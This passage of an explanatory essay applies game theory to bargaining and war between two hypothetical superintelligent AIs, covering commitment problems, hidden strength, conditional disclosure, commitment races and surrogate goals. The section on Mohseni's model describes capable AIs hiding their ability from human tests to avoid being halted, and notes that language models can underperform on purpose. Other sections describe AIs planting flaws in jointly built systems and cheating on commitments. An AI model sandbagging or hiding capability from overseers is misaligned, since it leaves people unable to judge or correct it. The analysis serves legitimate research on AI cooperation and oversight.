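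Other mechanisms can support cooperation without anyone reading code. *CoopEval* (2026) tests language-model agents in social dilemmas under four of them. In one, the same agents play repeatedly without knowing when the game will end. In another, they change partners at random every round but can see each new partner's past behavior. Agents can also let a mediator play for them, or sign a contract to share what they gain from another's cooperation. Before play begins, each agent proposes a mediator or contract it has designed.

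With the payoffs above, a contract can remove the dilemma by requiring anyone who defects against a cooperator to pay the cooperator 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Each player now does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

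But the contract works only if someone collects the payment, and the mediator works only if it acts as designed. *CoopEval* guarantees both as part of the experiment. P and S would have to build the mediator or enforcer themselves, so they would again have to check a new AI for planted flaws. Repetition doesn't remove the problem either, because a deal that ends with one side disarmed has a last round.

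### How well people can check an AI's goals today

People can't yet inspect an AI as thoroughly as S would need to inspect P. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody can look at a young AI and work out how the superintelligence it grows into would make choices. The AI could offer people tools for examining it, but they couldn't tell whether the tools worked. An AI that wasn't yet very intelligent might be wrong about its own future choices, and a very intelligent one could probably fool them.

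Duclaux and colleagues also see a wide gap between their toy programs and large neural networks such as language models. They expect mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's internal computations do, to help, because it might identify the features that let one AI predict another.

A model's developer has all the model's parameters, controls its training, and can run as many tests as it likes. S would have none of these advantages in inspecting P unless P granted them. If checking a model's goals is this hard for its developer, P's promise to open its code to inspection would give S little assurance with present methods.

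A superintelligence would be a far better inspector than any human team, but it would also be inspecting a far more complicated mind that might be trying to deceive it. The mathematics doesn't show whether the inspector's greater skill would outweigh these difficulties. Two AIs might avoid this problem by building a deliberately simple successor, but a successor that has to run most of an economy or police a galaxy can't be very simple.

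### What would settle the question

Researchers could test directly whether one model can detect another that will cheat. They could train some models to keep agreements and others to break them once the other side can no longer respond, and also train the cheats to pass inspection. Another model of equal ability would examine their parameters, run copies of them and decide which to trust. If it caught well over 77% of the cheats with few false alarms, and kept doing so as both inspectors and cheats grew more capable, the case for deals based on mutual inspection would be much stronger. If cheats became harder to catch with each generation, P and S would do better to rely on borders and weapons counts, which don't require either to understand the other's mind.

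A separate test of joint construction could have two teams with opposed aims build and train one small model together. Each team would earn a reward for planting a flaw and another for finding the other team's. The share of flaws that went undetected would show how much joint construction protects each side. Researchers could then repeat the test with AI agents in place of the human teams.

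## Hidden strength and shifting power

Two AIs might fight even if each could prove it would keep its promises. One may not know how strong the other is, or may expect the other to grow too strong to be held to any deal.

Suppose S has built its weapons in secret. S is either weak, with a 20% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 60% chance. S knows which, but P considers the two equally likely. War destroys 20% of the stock, so war is worth 0.16 to a weak S and 0.48 to a strong one. P makes one final offer, and S accepts if the offer is worth at least as much as war.

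| P's offer to S | If S is weak | If S is strong | Average worth to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | S accepts, P keeps 0.52 | S accepts, P keeps 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.16 | S accepts, P keeps 0.84 | S refuses, war is worth 0.32 to P | 0.58 |

P does better on average with the low offer, so it rationally accepts a 50% risk of war. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes this as a trade-off between risk and return. S is more likely to accept a larger offer, but P then keeps less.

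S can't solve the problem by announcing that it is strong. A weak S would say the same thing to get 0.48 instead of 0.16, so P has no reason to believe the claim. P would make the safe offer if it thought the chance that S was weak was less than about 38%, or if war would destroy more than about 29% of the stock.

The risk of war here comes partly from P's power to make the final offer. War is worth 0.48 to P on average, so any split that gives S between 48% and 52% is better than war for P and for both a weak and a strong S. A rule that kept P from gambling could pick one of these splits. But if P thinks S is 80% likely to be weak, war is worth about 0.58 to P, and no single split satisfies both P and a strong S. A deal would have to give a weak S less than a strong one, so a weak S would claim to be strong. In that case, no procedure that relies on S to report its own strength can guarantee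 peace.

### Proving strength

If S can prove its strength, it may reveal it without any pressure from P, which economists call unravelling. Suppose S's chance of victory is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 60%, and P offers the Nash split for its best estimate of that chance. Estimates of 20%, 40% and 60% would give S 26%, 42% and 58% of the stock, respectively.

If S stays silent, P assumes S has an average chance and offers 42%. An S with a 60% chance therefore proves it and gets 58%. P now knows that a silent S has a chance of 20% or 40%, so it offers only 34%, and an S with a 40% chance does better by proving its chance too. Only the weakest S has nothing to gain from proof, so P infers that a silent S has a 20% chance and offers it 26%.

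The result depends on S gaining when P learns how strong it is. S gains nothing this way when P makes a final offer, because once P has seen proof that S is strong, it offers exactly 0.48, which is what S expects from war. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyzes situations like this, in which the other side would use full knowledge to push the informed side down to its minimum. Being able to prove its strength can even leave the informed side worse off. Suppose P thinks S is 70% likely to be strong. If S has no way to prove its strength, P makes the safe offer of 0.48, which S gets whether it is strong or weak. If S could prove its strength and P took silence as a sign of weakness, a strong S would still get 0.48, but a weak S would fall to 0.16.

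P can give a strong S a reason to prove its strength by promising it a reward. In the original example, P could promise up to 0.68 to an S that proves it is strong, and still do no worse than by gambling. But the promise works only if S believes it, and S has reason to doubt it because P would prefer to cut the offer back to 0.48 once it has the proof.

Proving strength may also reveal too much. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that can show inspectors how strong its army is only by also letting them see its weak point. Its rival knows the weak point is in one of two places, but not which, and won't risk attacking the wrong one.

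Suppose S's weak point is a reactor. A sneak attack on the right site would lower S's payoff by 0.30 and raise P's by 0.05, while an attack on the wrong site would lower P's by 0.10. P won't attack with only an even chance of picking the right site, but it will attack if an inspection reveals the reactor's location. The most P could then offer a proven strong S without doing worse than it would in war is 0.73, which would leave S with 0.43 after the attack. S expects 0.48 from war, so it refuses the inspection, P makes its low offer, and they fight. Unravelling can also fail because proof takes too many resources, or because P doesn't know whether S can prove anything.

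### Disclosure with conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting S reveal its strength only to a rival that has already bound itself not to misuse the information. Each player chooses a device that reads the other player's device and then determines what its own player discloses and does.

P's device could commit P to giving S 0.53 if S is strong and 0.21 if S is weak, and to never attacking the reactor. S's device discloses S's strength only if P's device contains this commitment. If either device departs from the plan, the other discloses nothing and goes to war. P expects 0.63 on average from the deal, compared with 0.58 from the gamble, and S gets 0.05 more than before whether it is weak or strong.

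Their theorem covers any achievable outcome that gives each player, whatever its secret, at least as much as it could expect if the others did their worst to it without revealing their own secrets. Devices exist that produce this outcome, and no player can gain by switching to another device. Every efficient outcome that meets the minimum is therefore available. The theorem assumes that:

- each player can prove its secret and can't fake the proof;
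- the devices really bind the players and can respond to each other;
- before learning their own secrets, the players agree on how likely each possibility is;
- they share a source of random numbers that they all trust.

An earlier theorem by Forges, for players who can't prove anything, also required that no player could gain by lying. The 0.53 and 0.21 deal doesn't meet that requirement, because a weak S would claim to be strong. Conditional disclosure removes the requirement, since a weak S can't prove that it is strong.

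The devices in the theorem recognize only the exact partners they were designed for. To make them more flexible, DiGiovanni and Clifton extended Oesterheld's program that simulates its opponent. With a small probability ε, their program discloses its secret and keeps to the deal without checking that the other will. This lets a cheat gain up to

*u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where *u* is the largest payoff any player could get. If *u* is the whole stock and ε is 1%, the limit is about 2% of the stock.

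P might also read S's secrets directly from the code S shows it. To prevent this, S could keep its secrets in a separate module and show P only the code that makes its decisions. Alternatively, both AIs could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other completely but could not act outside the box, and they would report only what the devices had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would erase its contents.

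P and S would have to build the box together, and either could plant a flaw in it. But the box would do much less than a successor that runs an economy. If the only permitted reports were "strong" and "weak", and both copies had to approve the report, P's copy would have little chance of smuggling out the reactor's location.

DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their framework as an ideal that no current AI system or human institution meets. They doubt that separately trained AIs would understand each other's commitments unless their developers had coordinated. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that revealing code or strategies may be impractical and that different agents' commitments may be incompatible. Like Tennenholtz's result, the theorem permits many different deals, and two devices each set to accept only a different deal would each register the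 other as cheating.

### Can an AI mention a secret weapon safely?

Slepnev had suggested something similar in the discussion of his 2017 post. If S would lose a hidden advantage by revealing it, the AIs could agree on a way to check it, and P could commit beforehand to giving S more if the check confirmed the advantage. His critics replied that S weakens its advantage just by saying it has one.

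Suppose S's strength comes from a secret weapon, and a warning would let P take precautions that cut S's chance of victory from 60% to 50%. If S mentioned the weapon and the talks then failed, the value of war to S would fall from 0.48 to 0.40. S can avoid this loss if AIs routinely request such checks, whether or not they have anything to reveal, because P then learns nothing from the request. S should also let the check begin only after P has bound itself.

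P still learns from the check that S has something. This matters little if they merge soon afterwards. If they stay separate, P can spend centuries looking for the weapon and preparing for it, so S needs a deal that will hold even after its advantage is gone.

The critics also asked what would happen if the advantage was a way to cheat on commitments. This objection is more serious because the theorem assumes that commitments bind. An AI that knew how to break them would have no reason to admit it, and a check that relied on the same kind of commitment might not detect this. To allow for this, P would have to keep its weapons until S could no longer gain much by cheating.

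Another objection was that both sides would have to share everything with a neutral arbiter powerful enough to enforce the result, so they would need something like a merged superintelligence before they could start to bargain. The box partly addresses this, because the original AIs learn only the agreed report. But the box can't make P hand over the larger share, so the AIs still need some means of enforcement.

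### When one side is growing

One critic noted that a weaker side can drag out negotiations while it gains power. This can lead to war even if neither side has secrets.

Suppose P has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but S is growing faster, and P's chance will soon be 20%. If war destroys a fifth of the total value, which we set at 1, war now is worth 0.48 to P and 0.32 to S. Once S has grown, war will be worth 0.64 to S, so S will reject any deal that leaves P more than 0.36. That is less than P expects from war now, so P attacks.

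Both would be better off if S could bind its future self to an even split, which would give each 0.50. S would promise this today, but once it had grown, it could get more by fighting than by keeping the promise, and P knows this.

Powell shows that shifting power makes commitment fail when the shift is large compared with what war destroys. If P's chance of winning falls from *p* to *p*′ and war destroys a fraction *d*, waiting gives P at most 1 − (1 − *p*′)(1 − *d*), while attacking gives it *p*(1 − *d*). A patient P attacks if

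(*p* − *p*′)(1 − *d*) > *d*.

In the example, the left side is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and the right side is 0.20. P would have waited if its chance of victory were going to stay at or above 35%.

S might also be able to prevent an attack by letting P use the whole stock until S had finished growing. P would gain as much from this as it expects from attacking if that period accounted for about 19% of all the value the stock will ever yield. Powell therefore emphasizes shifts that are rapid as well as large. But nearly every large shift in power is rapid for an AI that cares about the next billion years, because it would gain almost nothing from temporary use of the stock, even for a thousand years.

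He finds the same mechanism when striking first gives an advantage. Suppose attacking first adds 15 percentage points to a side's chance of victory. Attacking first is then worth 0.60 to P and 0.44 to S. These add up to more than the whole stock, so no split can deter both. An AI that keeps talking gives its rival a chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the rival. An advantage of more than 12.5 points is enough to cause war at this level of destruction.

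The deal itself can also shift power if the parties are bargaining over something that makes its owner stronger, such as a strategic hill or a chip factory. Powell describes a result of Fearon's in which the weaker side keeps conceding instead of fighting, as long as each concession shifts the odds of winning only slightly. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, a single concession has to shift those odds by at least 25 percentage points to cause a war. Powell thinks jumps that large are less plausible between states. Two AIs might face a jump that large if a single factory made most of their chips.

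### Binding the stronger side

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* treats power shifts as a particular danger between humans and AI. AI systems become more capable, sometimes in sudden jumps, as developers add computing power and data, and they may eventually improve themselves. The paper recommends capping increases in AI capabilities.

S could accept a cap on its own growth for selfish reasons. If it stopped growing when P's chance of victory had fallen to 35%, it could offer P 0.48 and keep 0.52, much more than the 0.32 it expects from war now. P would have to check that S had stopped, which could be hard, since counting S's chips wouldn't show whether S had found better algorithms. S could instead share its improvements with P as it made them, so that both kept growing and the odds stayed at 60–40.

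A merger would avoid the problem if P and S could complete it before the shift. S could also change its own goals to include P's share, so that its future self would want to honor the deal. Either way, P would have to verify the new goals, and would face the difficulties of reading another AI's code.

Better information doesn't remove this cause of war and can bring it on. In Powell's example, Britain was unsure for years in the 1930s how much Hitler wanted, and war came after it had become more confident that it couldn't satisfy him. Suppose P thinks there is a 50% chance that S will grow. P could get up to 0.36 later if S grows and up to 0.68 if it doesn't, for an average of up to 0.52, so P may choose to wait. If an inspection then showed that S was certain to grow, P would attack.

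### Humans facing a growing AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies this theory to humans and an increasingly capable AI. Mutualism means that each side is better off than it would be without the other. Bargaining doesn't guarantee this, because it ensures only that each side does at least as well as it would if the talks failed, and failed talks could leave humans worse off than they were before AI.

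In the model, humans can end up better off than before under an AI that doesn't care about them only if it needs them enough or they can do it enough harm. Suppose AI has tripled what humans can do with the same resources, so they need a third of all resources to live as well as they used to. If the AI could produce 80% as much without them, and they could destroy another 5% of its potential output, their leverage would add up to 25%, which is less than a third, so they would end up worse off.

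Mohseni also proves that both sides can end up worse off than they could have been when the AI can't commit to a future deal. After a first deal, humans can either halt the AI's development and keep that deal, or let development continue and bargain again when the AI is stronger. They halt whenever they expect the later deal to be worse for them, even if some other later deal would have left both sides better off. If the AI could commit in advance to a share in the later deal, the two sides would avoid this loss.

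If the AI cared enough about humans, the commitment could be unnecessary, but a moderate amount of concern can make wasteful halts more common. In a numerical example, Mohseni varied how independent the AI would become and how much bargaining power it would have. Wasteful halts occurred in 65% of the combinations when the AI gave human interests no weight, in 86% when it gave them a weight of 0.8, in 43% at 0.99, and in none at 0.998 or above. At 0.8, the AI gives humans all the resources in the first deal, so humans have more to lose by continuing. These weights depend on the model's units, so they don't measure how well aligned a real AI would need to be.

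Suppose humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and such AIs aren't too common. If a highly capable AI gains 1 from continuing to run and loses 0.1 by hiding its ability, it hides unless tests would catch it at least 90% of the time. Aligned and misaligned AIs both hide in these conditions, so the tests don't reveal which AIs are capable, and hiding isn't evidence of misalignment.

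This is the reverse of the war example, where a strong S wanted P to know its strength. It is also harder to solve by disclosure. An AI can prove its strength by using it, but failing a test doesn't prove weakness, since a strong AI could fail on purpose. Mohseni notes that language models can already deliberately underperform on capability tests.

The commitment result also applies to P and S, since it relies on the same mechanism as Powell's. The main difference is that halting does no damage in Mohseni's model, while P may be able to stop S only by fighting a war that destroys a fifth of the stock. P should therefore tolerate some growth that humans with an off switch would stop.

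The result about hiding also applies here, so S would like to show its present strength and hide its expected growth. Proof that S is strong today could raise its share from 0.48 to 0.53, but proof that it is about to become much stronger could provoke an attack. P should therefore insist on an inspection that covers both present strength and expected growth.

The result about concern for the other side is less useful here. S has no concern for paperclips, and adding a little to its goals wouldn't help P, because an agent with linear goals puts all its resources into the goal with the larger weight. P needs a promise of a fixed share of the resources.

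Mohseni advises humans to build commitment devices while they can still halt the AI, because the terms will reflect each side's power at the time. P has the same reason to hurry, since it could get 48% to 68% of the stock today but only 16% to 36% after the shift. P should treat a long delay by S as a refusal.

### Testing hidden strength and growth

Researchers could test the private-information argument by giving one AI agent a hidden strength and having another agent make it a final offer. With the odds in the example, low offers should be common when fighting destroys less than 29% of the stock and rare when it destroys more. Researchers could then offer the first agent either a full inspection that also exposes a weak point, or a box that reports only "strong" or "weak". If strong agents refused the inspection but used the box, and fighting became rare even between agents from different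 developers, that would support conditional disclosure.

For shifting power, the most important unknown is whether an AI can bind a more capable version of itself. Researchers could train a model to keep a treaty, train it further on other tasks until it was much more capable, and then give it chances to gain by breaking the treaty. They could also have a model with roughly the original's capability predict which treaties would last. If most lasted and the predictions were accurate, a declining AI would have some reason to trust a growing one. If the commitment usually didn't survive further training, P would be safer with a cap on S's growth or a merger completed before the balance shifted.

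## Incompatible demands, threats and proposed remedies

An AI that can bind itself to keep a treaty can also bind itself to a demand. If P and S both commit to demands that add up to more than the whole stock, they will fight even though neither is bluffing or hiding anything.

Suppose P and S are equally strong and war would destroy 60% of the stock, so each expects 0.20 from fighting. Each must commit to demanding either 0.6 or 0.4 before it sees the other's commitment.

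| | S demands 0.4 | S demands 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| P demands 0.4 | 0.40 each | P 0.40, S 0.60 |
| P demands 0.6 | P 0.60, S 0.40 | War, 0.20 each |

If both demand 0.4, a fifth of the stock goes unused. If P thinks S will demand 0.6 with probability *q*, P expects 0.2*q* + 0.6(1 − *q*) from demanding 0.6, and 0.4 from demanding 0.4 whatever S does. P therefore expects more from demanding 0.6 whenever *q* is below 50%. If each AI thinks there is a 30% chance that the other will demand 0.6, each expects 0.48 from demanding 0.6, so both demand it and they fight.

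If they couldn't bind themselves, either could back down when it saw the clash, because 0.40 is better than 0.20. P might try to keep this option by binding itself to 0.6 unless S has done the same. But as DiGiovanni explains in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), a rival that knew about the exception could exploit it by making a high demand. P therefore has a reason to leave the exception out.

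### Racing to commit first

If S learns of P's demand for 0.6 before making its own, S does best to take 0.4. Each AI would therefore like to commit first. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to Chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve, but if both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

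Kokotajlo was writing about agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences, regardless of how the situation arose. Such an agent will threaten a rival that seems likely to give in, and will itself give in to a threat it believes.

An AI that learns about its rival's commitments before making its own has moved second, regardless of which AI commits earlier. Both AIs would benefit from learning more before they commit, but each has a reason to commit while it still knows little. A future superintelligence could therefore be stuck with a commitment it made when it was much less capable.

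Even defensive commitments can clash. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but one defines fairness by Nash's bargaining rule and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. They meet many years later and fight an all-out war. If S is risk averse and war leaves nothing, they could destroy everything over a difference of only about five percentage points between the shares the two rules assign.

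People fairly rarely carry out their threats in full, which might suggest that AIs would avoid doing so too. Kokotajlo replied that an AI can make a devastating commitment by changing its code, and may find it easier than a human would to convince others that the change is real. It may also worry less about its reputation if it doesn't expect to meet many other powerful agents.

He wasn't certain the problem was serious, and in later discussion he was fairly optimistic that AIs would handle it better than humans do. Few agents start out caring only about consequences, and most have picked up some resistance to exploitation. If enough potential victims resist, bullying wastes resources and may lead others to gang up on the bully. He still considered the problem one of his main priorities.

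One reader suggested that an AI could protect itself by refusing to look at its rival's commitments, because the rival would then have no reason to make them. But in the opening example, P and S already choose without seeing each other's demands, and they still fight if each bets that the other will yield.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Dai's updateless decision theory gives a different answer. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its rival, even if another choice looks better once the rival has demanded 0.6. If rivals can predict what S will do, the best policy may be to refuse any demand for more than half, because a rival that foresees the refusal gains nothing by making the demand.

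The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar case in 1984. Two people share an island, and one has a bomb and always carries out his threats. He forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. If each can see the other's character, the victim can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats. But the bomber later forgets this and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The victim refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that it was rational for the victim to become someone who always ignores threats, but irrational to ignore this one.

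A policy of refusal prevents threats only if the threatener knows about it and responds to it. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that gives itself an enormous dislike of yielding to blackmail and makes sure that potential blackmailers can see the change. This could deter a blackmailer that hasn't yet committed to its threat, but not one that has already bound itself to carry it out.

Kokotajlo argued that updatelessness can speed up the race to commit first. Becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so an AI has a reason to do it early. No real agent can work out every consequence of a policy beforehand, so it must decide how long to think before adopting one. The longer it thinks, the more it may learn about other agents' commitments that it would have preferred to influence.

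The best policy also depends on the agent's starting beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose an updateless P initially believed that a rival had a 30% chance of demanding 0.6. Always demanding 0.6 would then have looked better than always demanding 0.4. If P later meets an S that has bound itself to the same demand, P won't back down, because it judges the policy by the beliefs it had before they met. The two AIs then fight, even though both have followed the theory correctly.

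Yudkowsky doubts that perfectly rational superintelligences with common knowledge of each other would end up like this. His critics reply that P and S don't have common knowledge of each other when they choose their policies, and that different superintelligences may not settle on the same way of making decisions. Dai has worked on commitment races on and off since 2009 and isn't sure that a good solution exists even in theory.

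### Refusing unfair offers just often enough

Yudkowsky proposed a rule for dealing with a rival that demands too much. Suppose P demands 0.6 of the stock, S thinks 0.5 would be fair, and refusal leaves both with nothing. Under the rule, S accepts with a probability just under 5/6. P then expects slightly less than 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5, so it would have done better to ask for half.

If P can expect something from war, S has to refuse more often. Let *d* be P's demand, *f* the share that S considers fair for P, and *w* what P expects from war. The demand doesn't pay if S accepts with a probability below

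(*f* − *w*)/(*d* − *w*).

| P demands | S accepts just under this often if refusal leaves nothing | S expects about | S accepts just under this often if war leaves each 0.20 | S expects about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 83% | 0.33 | 75% | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 0.21 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 62.5% | 0.13 | 50% | 0.20 |

P expects just under 0.50 in every row. The rule also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. In the case where Nash's rule gives P 66.7% and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 61.8%, S would accept the larger demand almost 93% of the time, so the risk of ruin would be about 7%. Kokotajlo's two AIs, by contrast, are certain to fight.

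S still has to carry out its refusals. Once P has irrevocably demanded 0.6, S gets 0.4 by accepting and 0.2 by refusing, so an S that can't bind itself will always be tempted to accept. P must also be able to verify S's refusal probabilities, because it can't infer them from a single refusal.

The more basic problem is that the rule deters P only if P expects S to follow it. Suppose war leaves each AI 0.20 and P commits to demanding 0.6 before it knows which rival it will meet. If P expects half of its possible rivals to accept, the demand is unprofitable only if the others accept less than 50% of the time. If P expects three-quarters to accept, it won't be deterred even if the rest always refuse.

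P could also reverse the rule by examining S's idea of fairness and punishing S if that idea gives P too little. If S is expected to respond to incentives, it should then adopt P's idea of fairness. Yudkowsky thinks that a sufficiently intelligent agent would ignore such pressure and that the other side would lose by applying it. But S would lose too, and P may have adopted the strategy because it expected most rivals to give in.

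### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal does less to discourage threats, but it can remove the harm when someone carries one out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post.

Suppose P threatens to wreck some of S's factories unless S hands over 0.10 of the stock. If P carried out the threat, S would lose 0.20 and P would use up 0.05 of its own resources. S gives in 60% of the time. P therefore expects to gain 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.040, while S expects to lose 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.14.

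S now hands its decisions to a successor with the added goal of stopping P from melting a certain heap of P's own metal into useless lumps. The successor cares about this as much as about the factories. P can threaten to melt the metal instead, which would waste only 0.049. If the successor still gives in 60% of the time, P's expected gain rises slightly to 0.0404. S's expected loss, measured by its original goals, falls from 0.14 to 0.06, because S loses nothing when the successor refuses and P melts the metal.

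P can still extort resources from S, so it has no reason to resist the change. The surrogate threat should be slightly easier to carry out than a real threat that gets the same response, or P will be indifferent between them. DiGiovanni suggests making the difference larger if P doubts that the new goal is genuine, to compensate P for the risk that the surrogate threat won't work.

The danger is that S will stop taking surrogate threats seriously. A threat to melt P's metal is harmless by S's original goals, so S would like to refuse every time. If P foresees this, it will go back to threatening the factories. The same problem can arise indirectly if S plans to adopt a surrogate goal and resolves beforehand to resist more threats. Many researchers therefore think an AI should adopt the surrogate goal first and decide how to bargain afterwards, when it has something to lose from the new threats.

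### Surrogate goals in language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to build agents with surrogate goals from language models. With GPT-4's help, they wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person the model represents. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumors. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, which the model should ignore.

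The researchers compared four methods:

- a prompt explaining the surrogate goal;
- fine-tuning, which means further training on example responses;
- a three-step procedure that detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation;
- the same procedure with a model fine-tuned to do the translating.

The three steps run in separate conversations, so the model that decides whether to give in receives only an ordinary threat and can't refuse on the grounds that the original threat was harmless.

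Each method was tested by sampling 20 responses to each threat and checking whether models gave in to surrogate threats as often as the original models gave in to ordinary ones. Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, followed closely by the three-step procedure. The simple prompt did much worse. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable three-step results.

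A surrogate goal shouldn't change how an agent acts when there is no threat, for example by making it try to stop every fire that might burn a banknote. In 1,216 scenarios without threats, the three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%, depending on the model. The simple prompt changed them by a little over 5% when models reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when they didn't. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Neither fine-tuning nor the three-step procedure had much effect on tests of general ability, but the simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse, mostly because it refused more questions.

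The three-step procedure was therefore the best overall. But the models date from the GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, so the exact scores are weak evidence about current systems. The scenarios also allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing, and the threatener never chose between a real threat and a surrogate one. The experiment shows that a model can respond to both kinds of threat in the same way, but it does not show that a rival would believe this and switch to surrogate threats.

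### Changing what happens when demands clash

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever their original strategies were. Let *p* stand for the programs that P and S would have used to bargain, and let *f* be a rule that turns them into new programs, *f*(*p*). The rule is a safe Pareto improvement over a set of programs if

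*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*)

for each party *i* and every *p* in the set, where *u*ᵢ is that party's expected utility. Some definitions also require that at least one party do strictly better in at least one case.

Suppose P and S keep their original demands but agree that if both demand 0.6, they will toss a coin for 80% of the stock and leave the rest unused instead of fighting. The coin toss is worth 0.40 to each.

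| Demands | Originally worth to P and S | Worth with the new fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.4 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0.40 and 0.40 |
| P 0.6, S 0.4 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 |
| P 0.4, S 0.6 | 0.40 and 0.60 | 0.40 and 0.60 |
| Both 0.6 | 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.40 |

The fallback leaves neither AI worse off in any row, so both can accept it without agreeing on what is fair or who would have given way. They might turn down an even split, though. If each thought the other only 10% likely to demand 0.6, each would expect 0.56 from demanding 0.6 itself, which is more than the 0.50 from an even split. With the fallback, each would expect 0.58.

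Leaving a fifth of the stock unused after a clash removes S's incentive to hold out when it expects P to demand 0.6. With a fallback of 0.40 for each AI, S gets 0.40 whether it yields or clashes. If the fallback were 0.50 each, S would rather clash, and P would get 0.10 less than if S had yielded.

Even this fallback could tempt both AIs to raise their demands, since a clash is no longer worse than yielding. Suppose that without the fallback, each AI demands 0.6 half the time and expects 0.40 on average. The fallback raises this average to 0.45 if neither AI changes its behavior. But if it leads both to demand 0.6 every time, they always clash and the average returns to 0.40.

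The parties therefore need some assurance that the fallback won't change their demands. One condition, which DiGiovanni calls participation independence, is that an AI makes the same demands as it would if its rival hadn't accepted the fallback. Another, foreknowledge independence, is that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that its rival wouldn't accept. An AI could satisfy the first condition but violate the second if it demanded 60% from every rival only because it expected most of them to accept the fallback. Researchers don't yet agree on whether the second condition is necessary.

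The fallback could also be a simulated war, as Slepnev suggested. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, one AI demands half the control over a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Both AIs keep their demands but agree that if talks fail, each will try to take over without using the device. They may still fight, but less destructively.

### How often the improvements exist

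Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in 2022 for games that players delegate to representatives. In *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025), they compare games using two assumptions. The first is that players never use a move if some other move is better whatever their opponents do. The second is that players play two games in corresponding ways if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of each player's payoffs.

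*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies these assumptions to Chicken. The players first make symbolic moves, which have no effect by themselves, and then carry out the action they have agreed to attach to the result.

| Symbolic moves | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
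| Only the first player dares | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Only the second player dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

The second player has an extra move, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. It would never concede voluntarily because swerving is always better for it. But if only the first player symbolically dares, they can agree that the second concedes and the first transfers 3 to it, leaving them with 5 and 3. If both symbolically dare, they use a lottery with a 5/12 chance of a real crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.

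Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the game has the same strategic structure and players should make the same choices as before. No result is worse for either player than it was in the original game.

This method can't help P and S in the opening example. When exactly one of them yields, they already use the whole stock, so any improvement would have to leave both of those outcomes unchanged. Each AI gets 0.6 in one outcome and 0.4 in the other, and the only rescaling that preserves both numbers changes nothing. The 0.40 fallback avoids this limit by improving only the clash, but this changes the strategic structure, so the fallback needs the additional assurance about demands.

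Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a method that uses an outside bettor. P and S would always divide the stock peacefully, but if their demands clashed, they would keep only 0.20 each and give the other 0.60 to the bettor. If both demanded 0.4, the bettor would get the unused 0.20. A bettor who thought each AI equally likely to make either demand would expect 0.20 from this contract, and might pay that much for it in advance. That payment would give P and S an extra 0.10 each whatever happened, without changing the incentives between them. But they would need a third party that had its own resources and trusted them to pay.

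To test how widely the methods apply, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine moves per player, with payoffs drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. They searched for safe Pareto improvements that the players could reach through different kinds of agreement.

| Method | Games with an improvement | Only one player can gain | Both can gain and prefer the same improvement | Both can gain but prefer different ones |
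|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5% | 0% | 4.9% | 2.7% |
| Giving representatives different goals | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| Symbolic moves | 9.0% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Symbolic moves, with the option to destroy some of one's own payoff | 10.6% | 2.6% | 4.9% | 3.2% |
| Symbolic moves with payments between players | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

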